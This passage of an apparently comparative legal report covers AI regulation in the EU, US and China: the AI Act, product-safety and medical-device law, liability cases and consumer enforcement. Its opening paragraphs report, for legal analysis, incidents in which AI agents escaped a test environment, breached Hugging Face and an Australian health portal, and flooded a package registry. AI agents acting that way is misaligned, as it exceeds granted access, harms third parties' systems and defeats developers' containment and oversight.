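The European Commission has treated the incidents as a matter for the AI Act's duties on model developers. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both handed over documents voluntarily, but that the AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information. Formal investigations could open in December 2026 or January 2027, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026), though the Commission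 says only that it is assessing the replies.

Some lawyers doubt that the EU AI Act covers the incidents. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market or into service. The law should not undermine research, according to *Recital 25* in the Act's explanatory preamble. The exemption does not cover "testing in real-world conditions", but the Act uses that phrase for trials of a system for its intended purpose, and these agents were not supposed to leave the laboratory.

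There are two main replies. In *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, Pistillo (2025) distinguishes testing from internal deployment, in which a company gives its own staff a model to use. He argues that the Act covers internal deployment unless the model's only purpose is scientific research. The Act would then cover a model that also helps the legal department, but only if there is some link to the EU, which an office in California may not provide. The other reply is that developers of the most powerful models must assess and reduce risks along the "entire model lifecycle", including before release, so a failure to contain a test can be a failure of risk assessment. Stanciuc notes that the people who spoke to Bloomberg about the planned investigations made a similar point.

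The second reply works best for a model that the developer means to sell in the EU. The Institute for Law & AI points out that the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face breach was an internal one that OpenAI did not intend to release. Agents running on another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, also took part, and OpenAI released that model on 9 July, while the incident was under way. That release during the incident probably gives the Commission its best claim to jurisdiction. Its case would be much weaker if only the internal model had been involved.

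OpenAI reported the Hugging Face incident to the AI Office, but not a May incident in which its agents flooded a public registry of software packages. It has not said whether it reported a June breach of an Australian government health portal. A duty on developers that begins when a model goes on sale can therefore miss the same events that a rule on use misses. California's law, however, requires large developers to assess the risks of models they use only internally.

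Unreleased models can also produce dangerous knowledge without any accident. Suppose a developer tests an unreleased model, and the model finds a mathematical weakness in the cryptography that protects online banking. At that point, no agent has left the laboratory and nobody has come to harm.

A rule on use would apply only once somebody exploited the weakness. But a ban on such tests would be worse, because the weakness would still exist and someone less careful might find it first. The outcome would depend on whom the developer told, how it protected the result, and how much time it gave others to change their systems. A law could regulate those decisions, but it would have to bind developers, since nobody else would know there was anything to report.

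### Published weights

Open-weight models hardly weaken rules on known uses. If a hospital downloads a model, its regulator still knows where to find it, and the hospital can test the model as thoroughly as Engler wanted. The upstream–downstream game also becomes simpler. A maker that gives its model away and takes no share of the revenue has no commercial reason to invest in safety, so a rule on the downstream firm can't make the maker invest less. The hospital or its supplier then has to do all the safety work, unless the maker cares about its reputation.

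Open weights make both approaches less effective against criminals. No provider can refuse requests or notice patterns in them, and nobody can recall published weights, so the developer has to prevent misuse before publication. To do so, it would rely on tests that Wang and colleagues consider unreliable for generative models.

Model weights also cross borders more easily than the legal duties attached to them. Wang and colleagues ask what an EU regulator should do when a local firm adapts a published model whose foreign developer probably broke EU data law in training it. The local firm did nothing wrong in the training, and the developer may have no office in Europe. A few weeks after the American order against Anthropic, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released its Kimi K3 model and then published the weights. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser,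 2026) argues that US export controls can't stop the spread of frontier AI.

A strict developer-level law in one country may still allow time to prepare defences, if the models it restrains are more advanced than those anyone can download. Banks can use that time to change how they identify customers, software companies to fix their products, and laboratories to tighten their screening. These defences work against both open and closed models, but preparing them requires knowing which abilities are coming, and the developers of the most advanced models usually find out first.

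## Extending product-safety law to AI

Product-safety law has a long record of preventing harm. Lifts, power saws and heart monitors have to meet legal requirements before they go on sale, and supporters of application-focused rules would add AI to the same checks. The EU did this for machinery in July 2026 and is considering it for medical devices. This is the closest real test of building on existing law, although the new machinery requirements don't have to apply until August 2028.

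### From design to recall

Suppose a company wants to sell a table saw with a camera that stops the blade when a hand comes too close. EU product law works in five steps:

1. Legislators set essential requirements, such as protecting the user from the moving blade. These describe the result and leave the design to the maker.
2. Standards bodies turn the requirements into measurements, such as how fast the blade must stop. Following a standard is voluntary, but a maker that follows a harmonised one gets the presumption of conformity.
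3. The maker carries out a conformity assessment. It can assess many products itself, but for riskier ones it must hire a notified body, a testing organisation that a national government has designated for this work.
4. The maker signs a declaration of conformity and puts the CE mark on the saw. The mark is the maker's own statement that the saw complies, and no government office has to approve it.
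5. Market surveillance authorities check products on sale. They can demand the technical file, test samples and order a recall.

A company that completes these steps can sell the saw in all 27 member states.

The AI Act applies mainly at the third step. AI that is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, is high-risk only if product law requires an outside assessment. For most kinds of product, the maker then follows the existing assessment procedure, which must also cover the Act's requirements on training data, record-keeping, human oversight, accuracy and security.

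Linking product-safety law to AI rules makes manufacturers depend on AI standards. Some product laws let manufacturers skip outside assessment if they follow harmonised standards throughout. Under the European Union's Omnibus, manufacturers whose products contain high-risk AI can do this only if they also follow standards or Commission specifications that cover all the AI requirements. Because the AI standards are late, some manufacturers may have to pay for an outside assessment they could otherwise have avoided.

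### Machinery moves to its own law

The AI Act's high-risk requirements no longer apply directly to machinery, so the Commission must add matching requirements to the Machinery Regulation. It must do this through delegated acts, which are secondary rules that the European Parliament or the Council can block. These acts must reflect the AI Act's technical requirements and its duties on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and incident reporting. They must apply by 2 August 2028, when the high-risk duties start for AI in other products. Until machinery has its own AI standards, manufacturers can rely on the standards for the AI Act.

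Parliament had wanted to move all the remaining product laws in the same way, but the final text moved only machinery, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). In *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*, EUROGIP expects a company that makes both an AI safety component and the machine around it to need one assessment instead of two. It adds that the duties are supposed to move rather than disappear, and that the effect depends on what the Commission writes.

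That dependence limits how much work the reform can save. If the Commission copies the AI Act's requirements faithfully, makers will do much the same work under a different law and will mainly avoid repeated paperwork. Looser requirements would save them more work but give people less protection. The Commission also has to add the new rules as "health and safety requirements", which may leave little room for the Act's concern with fundamental rights. For example, such requirements might not cover a warehouse robot that never hits anyone but records how often each worker stops to rest.

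For products that stay under the AI Act, the Commission can limit individual duties that product law already covers equally well. After it adopts an act limiting a duty, Parliament or the Council has three months to object, or six with an extension. Cuatrecasas' *Council of the EU approves Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) lists medical devices, toys, lifts and watercraft among the sectors concerned. The Commission has to compare the AI Act with product law separately for each duty. For example, medical device law already requires evidence that diagnostic software is accurate, so the Commission might limit the AI Act's duty on accuracy. Device law has much less detail on how well the training data must represent patients, so the AI Act's duty on that would probably stay.

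The narrower definition of "safety component" removes some AI from the high-risk tier. For example, software that predicts which floor people want, so that a lift arrives sooner, would normally fall outside the definition. Software that detects a person between the closing doors would count as a safety component because its failure could hurt someone, even if the lift company advertised it as a convenience. The Omnibus also excludes from that tier products that need an outside assessment only for reasons unrelated to safety, such as harmless radio interference.

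The new definition does nothing for most diagnostic software, which is itself the regulated product and not a component of one.

### The proposal to move medical devices

On 16 December 2025 the Commission proposed a wider reform of medical device law. Amand-Eeckhout's *Medical devices* (2026) reports that an evaluation had blamed the current rules for unnecessary costs and administrative bottlenecks. The Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine* (2026) explains that, under the proposal, AI devices would stay within the AI Act's scope but would no longer have to meet its high-risk requirements, though the Commission could add specific requirements later. The law firm Simmons & Simmons says in *EC proposes changes to AI in vitro medical device regulation* that none of those requirements would apply to a device unless the Commission adopted an act that expressly applied them.

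The proposal for devices therefore offers a weaker guarantee than the law on machinery:

| Product | How AI requirements reach it | Must the Commission act? |
|---|---|---|
| Toys, lifts and, for now, medical devices | The AI Act applies through the product's own assessment, except for duties that the Commission limits | Yes, by 2 August 2027 |
| Machinery | The Commission writes them into the Machinery Regulation | Yes, and they must apply by 2 August 2028 |
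| Aircraft | The Commission takes them into account when it writes certain aviation rules | Only when it writes such rules |
| Medical devices under the December 2025 proposal | The Commission may apply some of them | No |

Device makers favour the change. MedTech Europe's *Smarter regulation, not deregulation* gives the example of software that helps pathologists detect cancer. Its maker must already prove clinical validity, monitor the product after sale and manage its safety throughout its life, so the trade group argues that a separate procedure for the AI would repeat this work without making patients safer. But the amended AI Act doesn't require a separate procedure, because the AI requirements form part of the device assessment. The argument is stronger against overlapping requirements, which the Commission can already remove one at a time.

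Health Action International's *Medical AI at Risk* (2026) objected to a similar amendment in Parliament. It argued that AI devices would keep the "high-risk" label but lose the meaningful duties that go with it, and that copying the AI Act's requirements into device law would not close the gap. The first objection is accurate for any period in which the Commission has added no requirements. The second is less convincing as a general rule, because a requirement on training data can protect patients equally well under either law if it is binding and enforced.

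MedTech Europe recalls that, in the Omnibus negotiations, the Council wanted devices to remain under both laws. Taylor Wessing expected the argument to continue in the reform of device law (*AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk*, 2026), and it has. Quotidiano Sanità's *Dispositivi medici con AI. Sei organizzazioni europee chiedono un unico percorso regolatorio* (2026) reports that in October six organisations asked Parliament and the Council to avoid duplication. Most were industry groups, but one was ESTRO, a professional society for radiotherapy.

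Parliament's health committee voted on the reform on 3 December 2026. RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions* reports that the committee largely kept the Commission's proposal. TÜV-Verband, a German association of testing organisations whose members earn money from independent checks, responded that exemptions from the AI Act and fewer independent checks could create new risks for patients. This response suggests that the AI exemption is still in the text. Parliament and the Council have not yet agreed on a final law, so device makers still have to prepare for the AI Act's duties to apply on 2 August 2028.

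### A scan reader in three jurisdictions

Existing law already covers some AI software. For example, some programs mark possible lung cancers on chest CT scans for a radiologist, who then makes the diagnosis. The United States, the EU and China all regulate such programs as medical devices.

| | United States | European Union | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk class | Usually II of three | IIa, IIb or III, depending on the harm an error could cause | Usually III of three |
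| Main evidence | Comparison with a device already on the market; tests of the software, often with radiologists | Clinical evaluation; from August 2028, also the AI Act's requirements | Technical tests, documents on the algorithm and its data, and a clinical evaluation, often with a trial |
| Who decides | The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) | A notified body | The National Medical Products Administration (NMPA) |
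| Updates | New submission if a change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, unless the FDA approved it in advance | The notified body must approve changes that could affect safety or performance | Change to the registration for major updates |

The FDA regulates software that reads medical scans under medical-device law, without an AI statute. In 2016 Congress exempted some programs that advise doctors from that law, but not programs that analyse medical images. Most of these image-analysis programs enter the market through the "510(k)" route, in which the company shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. If no suitable predecessor exists and the product poses low or moderate risk, the company can ask the FDA to create a new category for it. For software that both detects and helps diagnose suspicious findings, the company has to show how well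 the program performs alone and whether it improves radiologists' work. In a typical study, the same radiologists read scans with and without it.

By July 2025 the FDA's public list of AI-enabled devices had more than 1,200 entries, about three-quarters of them in radiology. The list is good evidence that a sector regulator can process many AI products, but weaker evidence that the products are safe, because it records authorisations rather than results in hospitals. Some devices are also authorised by comparison with earlier ones, and after a long chain of comparisons a new device can differ considerably from the last one that was thoroughly tested.

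EU law puts software in at least class IIa if doctors use its output for diagnosis. The class rises to IIb if a wrong decision could seriously harm the patient, and to III if it could cause death or irreversible damage. A missed lung cancer can be fatal, but a radiologist also looks at the scan, so the class of software that checks scans for lung cancer may depend on how its maker describes its purpose. All three classes require assessment by a notified body, which is why the AI Act treats such software as high-risk.

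China's NMPA is stricter about newer algorithms. Under its 2021 guidance, software that helps a doctor decide whether something is a lesion belongs to class III if its algorithm has no established record in medicine yet. Software that only measures or processes the image belongs to class II. Foreign companies must also appoint an agent in China.

The company could reuse much of its work, describing the algorithm once and running one large accuracy test for all three regulators, provided the scans represented the patients and scanners in each market. It would need to do further work before using the American comparison with an earlier product in a European clinical evaluation, and it could not use an FDA clearance in place of a Chinese registration. The three regulators want to know nearly the same things about the software, although they decide through separate procedures. This similarity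 supports Google's claim that medical rules are easier to align than rules on general-purpose models.

### Approving changes before they happen

Approval before sale suits a scalpel better than AI software, because the company may want to retrain the software every few months. If each new version needs a new application, patients may go on using a worse version while the regulator reviews the new one.

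In 2022, Congress authorised predetermined change control plans, which let companies make planned changes to medical devices without a new FDA submission for each one. Under FDA guidance, a company submits the plan together with its device. The plan lists the intended changes, explains how the company will collect data, retrain the model, and test and release each change, and assesses the benefits and risks. Once the FDA authorises the plan, the company can make those changes as long as it follows the plan and the device keeps its intended use.

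Suppose the company plans to retrain its scan reader on images from new brands of scanner. It promises to release a new version only if it can be confident that the version finds at least 90% of cancers. It tests each version on n scans with confirmed cancer that the program has never processed. If the program finds a share p of them, the lower end of the 95% confidence interval is roughly:

p − 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

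With 400 scans, a version that finds 372 cancers has a p of 0.93 and a lower end of about 0.905, so the company can release it. A version that finds 368 has a p of 0.92 and a lower end of about 0.893, so the old version stays in use. A real plan would also limit false alarms and check each scanner brand separately. The plan could not let the program declare scans healthy without a radiologist, because that would change its intended use.

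The same update would face different rules elsewhere. Under the AI Act, it would not be a substantial modification if the first conformity assessment had covered it, but European device law may still require the notified body's approval. Chinese guidance from 2022 treats retraining on more data as a major update if it produces a statistically significant change in performance from the registered version, even an improvement. The company could therefore have to run three versions of one program. A shared format for change plans would reduce this extra cost more than a shared risk classification would.

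Change control plans work only if the company controls the changes to its product. If a company builds a scan reader on another developer's general-purpose model, the reader may behave differently after the developer replaces that model, so the company would need a contract that keeps the old version available. The Omnibus helps a little by requiring a supplier whose model forms part of a high-risk system to agree in writing with the system's provider on the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply.

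### Cars and recalls

Vehicle law shows that governments can regulate the same product at different stages. In the EU, a national authority must approve a type of car before the maker can sell it, and the approval is valid in every member state. China also approves models before sale. In the United States, the maker itself certifies that a car meets federal safety standards. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) tests some cars after they go on sale, investigates defects and can order recalls.

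Self-certification leaves a gap for AI, because the federal standards mainly cover equipment such as brakes, lights and airbags, and they set no general test of how well software drives. In December 2023, after a long NHTSA investigation, Tesla recalled about two million cars because its Autopilot system did too little to keep drivers attentive. Most owners received the fix as a software update. Crashes continued, and the following April NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the update had worked.

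The American system lets companies improve cars quickly and lets regulators learn from real traffic, but people on the road bear the risk in the meantime. Prior approval reduces that risk only if the regulator knows what to test. Testing how well a car drives itself is harder than measuring its stopping distance, because no test track includes everything that happens on a street.

### Utah's prescribing pilot

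Oversight can also loosen in stages as evidence arrives. On 5 October 2026 a pilot began in Utah in which an AI system from the company Nolla Health issues new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. Becker's Hospital Review (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, describes the stages:

| Patients | Physician's role |
|---|---|
| First 100 | Approves every prescription before it takes effect |
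| Up to the 500th | Reviews the decisions afterwards |
| After that | Checks a weekly sample |

The system can choose only from a short list of topical treatments. Utah had previously let another company's AI renew nearly 200 common medications for chronic conditions, a more modest task because a clinician has already chosen the drug.

The design limits the damage from early mistakes and produces evidence that no laboratory test could. But it includes few patients for detecting rare harms. If n patients in a row suffer no serious error, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3/n at 95% confidence, which is 3% after 100 patients and 0.6% after 500. That uncertainty may be acceptable for acne creams but would not be for heart drugs, so a regulator who copied the stages would have to choose new thresholds for each use. The pilot also does not settle whether the software is a medical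 device under federal law.

The EU now allows more experiments of this kind. The Omnibus lets makers of AI in products such as medical devices test it in real conditions before sale, provided they have a plan and safeguards. By 2 August 2027, each member state must also have at least one operating regulatory sandbox, a supervised programme for developing and testing new AI.

### Products without a category

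A patient can photograph a scan and ask a general chatbot what it shows. The chatbot may give much the same answer as a specialised program. But device law, like the AI Act, depends largely on what the maker intends the product to do, so neither the FDA nor a notified body has necessarily checked the chatbot for this task. The FDA can look beyond the label to advertising and other evidence of intent, but a company that tells people not to use its chatbot for diagnosis has a good argument that it does not sell a medical device.

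Product law thus puts the heaviest burden on the company that admits its product is medical. The specialised scan reader needs clinical evidence, while the general chatbot can compete with it without providing any. Regulators could reduce the chatbot's advantage by treating widespread medical use that the maker knows about as evidence that the maker intends it. They would then face the problem Ball raised about regulating uses, because people use a general chatbot for almost everything.

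The amended AI Act has a similar gap. If a company turns someone else's general-purpose system into a high-risk one, it becomes the provider, and the original provider has to supply documents, warn of known failures and allow access for testing. But the original provider is exempt from these duties if it has clearly specified that its system must not be changed into a high-risk one. Lawyers will probably add that restriction to most terms of use.

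Product-safety law fits AI companions even less well, because they belong to no traditional product category and their main risks are emotional. China wrote new rules for them instead of extending its existing ones.

### Old models, rights and scarce assessors

The AI Act's exemption for systems already on the market also covers new units of an old model, if the maker lawfully sold at least one unit before the high-risk duties began. A company could therefore launch a scan reader in July 2028 and sell it for years without meeting those duties. It would also have a reason to avoid major improvements, because making one would trigger all the duties. Legislators could set an end date for old models, as they did for systems that public authorities use.

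Harm to people's rights is harder to fit into product law, which has no agreed test for fairness. But some problems involve both safety and rights. An AI system that reads scans and misses more cancers in women than in men is unsafe for women and may also discriminate against them. Medical-device law can address this if the regulator requires separate results for each group, because an average can hide the difference.

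A shortage of staff may be the most immediate constraint. New EU rules will set time limits for the notified bodies that assess medical devices, but won't cover contracts signed before 25 February 2027. Morgan Lewis' *Recent EU and UK Medical Devices Developments* (2026) reports that these bodies doubt they have the resources to comply. In March BVMed, the German medical device industry's association, complained in *AI Omnibus and MDR Revision* (2026) that notified bodies authorised under the AI Act were not yet available. The Omnibus lets existing bodies assess AI in the products they already cover if they meet conditions on competence and independence, but they must apply for a separate AI designation by 28 January 2028.

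A body applying for that designation has to name both the kinds of product and the kinds of AI it can assess. Image processing, generative AI and newer technologies such as agents have separate codes, so a body that knows medical scanners well can't assume it also understands chatbots. This is a sensible safeguard, but it may leave few assessors for products that combine an unusual use with a new technology.

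The United States has had staffing problems too. In February 2025 the FDA dismissed device reviewers, including AI specialists, and within days asked some of them to return. Sector regulators know their own products, but each needs people who also understand AI, and has to compete for them with other regulators and with the companies it regulates. A single AI regulator would need fewer of these specialists, but it would have to learn about products as different as lifts, saws and medical devices.

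## Extending liability, consumer and anti-discrimination law to AI

An injured person can still sue if pre-sale checks missed a fault or were not required. How well existing law protects people therefore depends on what a claimant can prove and on whether a victim or an agency brings the case.

### What a claimant has to prove

Suppose a clinic's chatbot mistakes a patient's melanoma for a harmless rash, and the delay in treatment does her lasting harm. Under fault liability, she has to prove that the supplier owed her a duty of care, took less care than a reasonable supplier would have, and harmed her as a result. Under strict product liability, it doesn't matter how careful the supplier was. She has to prove that the chatbot was defective and that the defect caused her harm.

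Strict liability helps claimants less than its name suggests, because one wrong answer doesn't make a chatbot defective, just as one missed melanoma doesn't make a doctor incompetent. A court has to decide how much safety people may expect or, in many American states, whether a reasonable alternative design would have avoided the harm. The American test brings back much of the argument about whether the developer took reasonable care, which strict liability was supposed to avoid.

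An expert can examine the crack in a broken ladder but cannot trace a wrong diagnosis to a line of code in an AI model. The model may give a different answer when someone submits the same photograph again, and the company may have replaced the version that made the diagnosis months ago. The company also holds the test results, training data and logs that could help the patient.

The patient can still lose on causation even if she proves that the company was careless. Suppose the chatbot misses 10 of every 100 melanomas, and a properly trained version would have missed 6 of those 10. Poor training then accounts for 4 of the 10 missed cancers, so there is a 40% chance that it accounts for hers. American courts usually ask whether the defendant's fault more likely than not caused the injury, so 40% is not enough. On statistics alone, all ten patients would lose, although the company's carelessness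 injured four of them. The patient could get stronger evidence by running her own photograph through a properly trained version, but perhaps only the company can do that.

### The EU's new Product Liability Directive

The EU has rewritten its strict liability law with these problems in mind. Directive (EU) 2024/2853 treats software as a product, whether it runs on a device or over the internet, and expressly includes AI systems. It exempts free and open-source software supplied outside any commercial activity, but a company that builds such software into a commercial product is liable for it. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law, and it applies to products that enter the market after that date. Older products stay under the 1985 directive.

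The patient still has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but the directive helps her in several ways:

- If she presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets.
- The court must presume a defect if the company fails to disclose that evidence, if the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use.
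- Once she has established a defect, the court must presume that it caused damage of the kind such a defect typically causes.
- If the technology is so complex that proof remains excessively difficult, she only has to show that a defect, or the causal link, is likely.

The company can rebut each presumption. The patient with a 40% chance might still lose, depending on how judges interpret "likely", but the disclosure order could give her the records she needs to find out what happened in her case.

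The directive also suits products that change after sale. A company stays liable for defects caused by its updates, or by its failure to supply security updates, as long as it controls the software. But it can generally avoid liability by proving that scientific knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect. Since nobody fully understands how large models reach their answers, AI companies will probably use this defence often.

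The second presumption ties liability to safety rules, so a claimant's case would be much easier if the supplier had ignored the AI Act's accuracy requirements. Those requirements don't bind medical software until August 2028, and by postponing them, the EU also postponed some of the directive's help for injured people. Medical-device law can fill part of the gap because its requirements already apply.

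The directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property and the loss of personal data. It doesn't cover discrimination, invasion of privacy or purely financial loss, so the job applicant whom a chatbot ranked 400th can't claim under it.

The AI Liability Directive, which the Commission proposed in September 2022 for claims based on fault, might have helped that applicant. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. If a claimant proved that a company had broken a relevant duty, and the breach was reasonably likely to have influenced the AI's output, the court would have presumed that influence. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement. The withdrawal matters little to the melanoma patient, who can rely on the product directive, but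 the applicant has to rely on equality law, data-protection law and the fault rules of whichever of the 27 member states hears the case.

### American chatbot cases

The United States has no national liability rule for AI. Courts mostly apply state law case by case. Lawsuits over the deaths of teenagers have brought courts closest to deciding whether a chatbot is a product.

Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, which runs the companion service Character.AI, after her 14-year-old son killed himself in February 2024. She argued that the service's design had made him dependent on a fictional character. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of her claims proceed in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about its design, such as missing age checks, but not for claims about the ideas its characters expressed. She declined to hold, at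 that stage, that the chatbot's output was speech under the First Amendment. She also let claims proceed against Google, which Garcia accused of supplying part of the product. In January 2026 the parties told the court they had agreed to settle.

That ruling is weaker than many accounts suggest. It was made on a motion to dismiss, where a judge assumes that the claimant's factual allegations are true and decides only whether the law would then allow the claim. Because the case settled, no jury decided whether the app was defective or caused the death. A trial court's ruling also does not bind other courts.

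*Raine v. OpenAI* raises the question of causation more directly. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died in April 2025, sued in a California state court that August. They allege that ChatGPT discouraged him from confiding in his family and helped him plan his death, and their claims include strict product liability and negligence. In its answer in November 2025, OpenAI denied causing the death. It cited his earlier suicidal thoughts and his breach of its terms of use, and said ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. The court had not ruled on the claims or defences by the end of 2025. Even with a complete record of the messages, a jury would have to decide what Adam would have done without them.

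Zhao, in *China sets a judicial benchmark for AI disputes*, reports that in March 2026 a California jury found Meta negligent in designing Instagram and liable for harm to a young user. A chatbot company may find it harder than Meta to blame someone else for its content, because its own model writes the messages, while Instagram mostly shows what other people post.

Claims over false statements have gone worse for claimants. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, a radio host sued over a ChatGPT answer to a journalist that falsely described the host as accused of embezzlement. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025, finding that the journalist had not believed the answer, the product carried warnings about errors, and Walters had shown neither negligence nor any loss.

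### China's Supreme People's Court

China has gone further than the United States in giving its courts a common approach. On 7 September 2026 the Supreme People's Court published an Opinion on disputes involving AI (*最高人民法院关于依法审理涉人工智能纠纷案件的意见*, 2026), with 24 articles on subjects from cloned voices to self-driving cars. As Zhao explains, it is a judicial policy document, so it creates no new law but guides judges in applying the Civil Code and other existing statutes. This makes it the purest example in the three jurisdictions of extending existing law to AI.

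Under article 3 of the Opinion, fault liability applies unless a statute expressly provides for no-fault liability or presumed fault, where the defendant must prove it was careful. To judge fault, courts weigh the setting in which someone used the AI, how autonomous and transparent it was, the risks, what the developer and provider did to prevent harm, what was technically possible, and how far the user could foresee and control the result. The court also wants judges to distinguish general from specialised models and open from closed ones. The duty of care therefore depends mainly on the application, but also on the type of model.

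According to Zhao, the court chose fault as the default because it thought heavier liability could discourage innovation while the industry is young. It had taken a similar line in its annual report in March, when its president told legislators that courts had allowed a "margin for error" in technological innovation (Dang, 2026, *China's top court says it treats AI cases with care*).

AI products with a physical form, such as self-driving cars, fall under stricter rules. In *规则转译*, the legal scholar Sun Haoliang (2026) explains that these products can injure people directly and so come under product liability, which in China requires a defect but not fault. To decide whether such a product is defective, courts consider its purpose, its ability to learn by itself and how much control the user had. Sun argues that generative AI, by contrast, mainly produces information and does not itself cause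 bodily harm.

This distinction works for a chatbot that gets a date wrong but not for one that misses a melanoma, because a patient who believes the answer may be harmed as badly as someone hit by a robot. The EU would treat both the diagnostic chatbot and the robot as products. In China, the patient would probably have to prove fault unless another rule covered the chatbot, for example because its supplier had registered it as a medical device.

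The court borrowed a rule from internet law for chatbots that defame people or expose private facts. Under article 7 of the Opinion, a provider is liable if it doesn't promptly take measures such as stopping the output after the victim notifies it with initial evidence and proof of identity. A user who deliberately prompts the model to produce the harmful content is also liable. A court official, Zhou Jiahai, said providers can't foresee every prompt or screen every answer in advance, according to the *Beijing News* commentary *小螺号｜最高法为AI划红线，划出创新的确定性* (2026). The rule is fair to providers, but the first victim of a false accusation may have no claim for what happened before the notice. Removing an answer is also harder than deleting a web page, because the model can produce the same falsehood in other words.

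Two earlier cases over false chatbot answers had different outcomes. According to Ivy Liang, a lawyer at Gowling WLG, a man asked a chatbot about university admissions in June 2025 and received a wrong campus address. When he objected, the chatbot repeated the error and offered him ¥100,000 if it proved wrong. He sued, and the Hangzhou Internet Court dismissed his claim in the fault-based ruling that Legal 500 describes. The provider had used the industry's common methods for improving accuracy and had warned users about errors, according to CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI “Hallucinations”* (2026). In the other case, the provider was liable after its chatbot invented a criminal charge, according to People's Court Daily's *技术不是“免责牌”，人工智能提供者需承担更多社会责任* (2026). The difference makes sense because a false criminal record can make someone lose a job, which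 is more serious than the nuisance of a wrong address.

Even so, proof remains difficult. Zhu Xiaofeng (2026), in *论人工智能生成错误个人信息的侵权责任*, finds causation especially hard to establish when generative AI produces false personal information. Zhu would presume fault where the defendant is handling personal information and require the claimant to prove it in other cases.

The Supreme People's Court addressed part of this problem through rules of evidence. Developers who deny infringing copyright must produce evidence about their training data and how the model works. A judge explained to reporters that nobody else can obtain this evidence (China Youth Daily's *最高法发布首部涉人工智能司法裁判规则文件*, 2026). If a party withholds documents or data without good reason, a court may accept the other side's account of what they contain. After a road accident, a court can also order the carmaker to hand over complete driving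 records, according to National Business Daily's *“临危甩锅”成历史！* (2026).

Those records matter because some driver-assistance systems switch off about a second before a crash, which lets the maker argue that the human was driving. If a defect and the driver's mistake together cause an accident, the victim can now seek compensation from both the driver and the maker or seller. Buyers can also sue over exaggerated claims about how well a car drives itself. A draft traffic law that reached China's legislature in August would make the manufacturer or importer of a fully self-driving car responsible for traffic offences committed while the system is driving.

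| | European Union | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic chatbot | Strict product liability, for products put on the market after 9 December 2026 | State law; a few courts have let product claims against chatbots proceed | Probably fault |
| Robot or car | Strict product liability | Product liability under state law | Strict product liability |
| False statement about a person | National law on fault or defamation | State defamation law | Fault; liability if the provider ignores a notice |
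| Access to the company's evidence | Court order once the claim is plausible | Broad pre-trial disclosure, but at high cost | Court order in vehicle cases; duty to produce evidence in copyright cases |

A developer that keeps good records of how it trained, tested and updated its AI will be in a better position under all three legal systems. But the same wrong diagnosis could make it liable in France even if it was not at fault, while in China the patient might have to prove that the developer was negligent. Even if product approvals were harmonised, companies' liability for approved products that fail would still differ.

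### Deceptive claims

Consumer agencies can act without waiting for an injured person to sue. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has used its general ban on unfair or deceptive practices against companies that exaggerate what their AI can do. DoNotPay, which advertised a "robot lawyer", agreed to pay $193,000 in a case the agency announced in 2024. In April 2025, under the Trump administration, the FTC brought a case against Workado, which claimed its software recognised AI-written text with 98% accuracy. In a test on ordinary text, the software was right only 53% of the time.

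The FTC can also act against unfair practices that involve no false claim. In 2023, without needing an AI statute, it barred the pharmacy chain Rite Aid for five years from using facial recognition for security, after the company's system had wrongly flagged customers as likely shoplifters, disproportionately in Black and Asian neighbourhoods.

But new leaders at an agency can interpret the same law differently. In 2024 the FTC obtained an order against Rytr, whose writing tool could produce detailed customer reviews that weren't based on anyone's experience. In December 2025 a new majority cancelled the order, saying it burdened AI innovation. Supporters of application-focused rules can defend that decision, because people who post fake reviews are still breaking the law, while Rytr only made a tool. Still, the reversal shows that a company can't learn its duties from the statute alone.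 In July 2026 the agency published a draft policy statement on the manipulation of AI outputs, according to the law firm Merits & Tree's *人工智能月刊* (2026). The draft was probably a response to President Trump's order on state AI laws.

The FTC's remedies are also limited. It usually can't fine a company for a first deceptive practice, and in 2021 the Supreme Court stopped it from using its quickest route to refunds. Consumers can't sue under the FTC Act themselves, though most can use similar state laws. Texas's AI law depends even more on one official's priorities. Only the attorney general can enforce it, companies get 60 days to correct curable violations, and penalties then range from $10,000 to $200,000 per violation, according to Bowen and Lölfing.

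China's internet regulator has made enforcement a priority. By July 2026, in the first phase of a campaign it began in April, it had acted against more than 14,000 AI products and removed over six million pieces of unlawful content, according to Merits & Tree. These figures show how active the regulator was but are little evidence that it protected consumers, since much of the content that is unlawful in China harms no consumer.

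### Credit and hiring

American credit law already gives rejected applicants a right to an explanation, which most AI laws only promise. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that rejects an applicant must provide the specific main reasons, or tell the applicant how to get them, usually within 30 days. The lender can't avoid this by saying that its model is too complex to explain. EU data-protection law offers similar protection. The Court of Justice ruled in 2023 that a credit agency's automated score can itself count as an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on it, so the agency can't leave all the legal duties to the lender.

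Employment law does not require employers to give reasons to every rejected applicant, so a claimant has to infer discrimination from hiring outcomes. American law recognises two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment is intentional. For example, the tutoring company iTutorGroup programmed its software to reject women over 55 and men over 60, and in 2023 it paid $365,000 to settle a case brought by the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC). Disparate impact occurs when a practice that looks neutral disadvantages one group without good reason.

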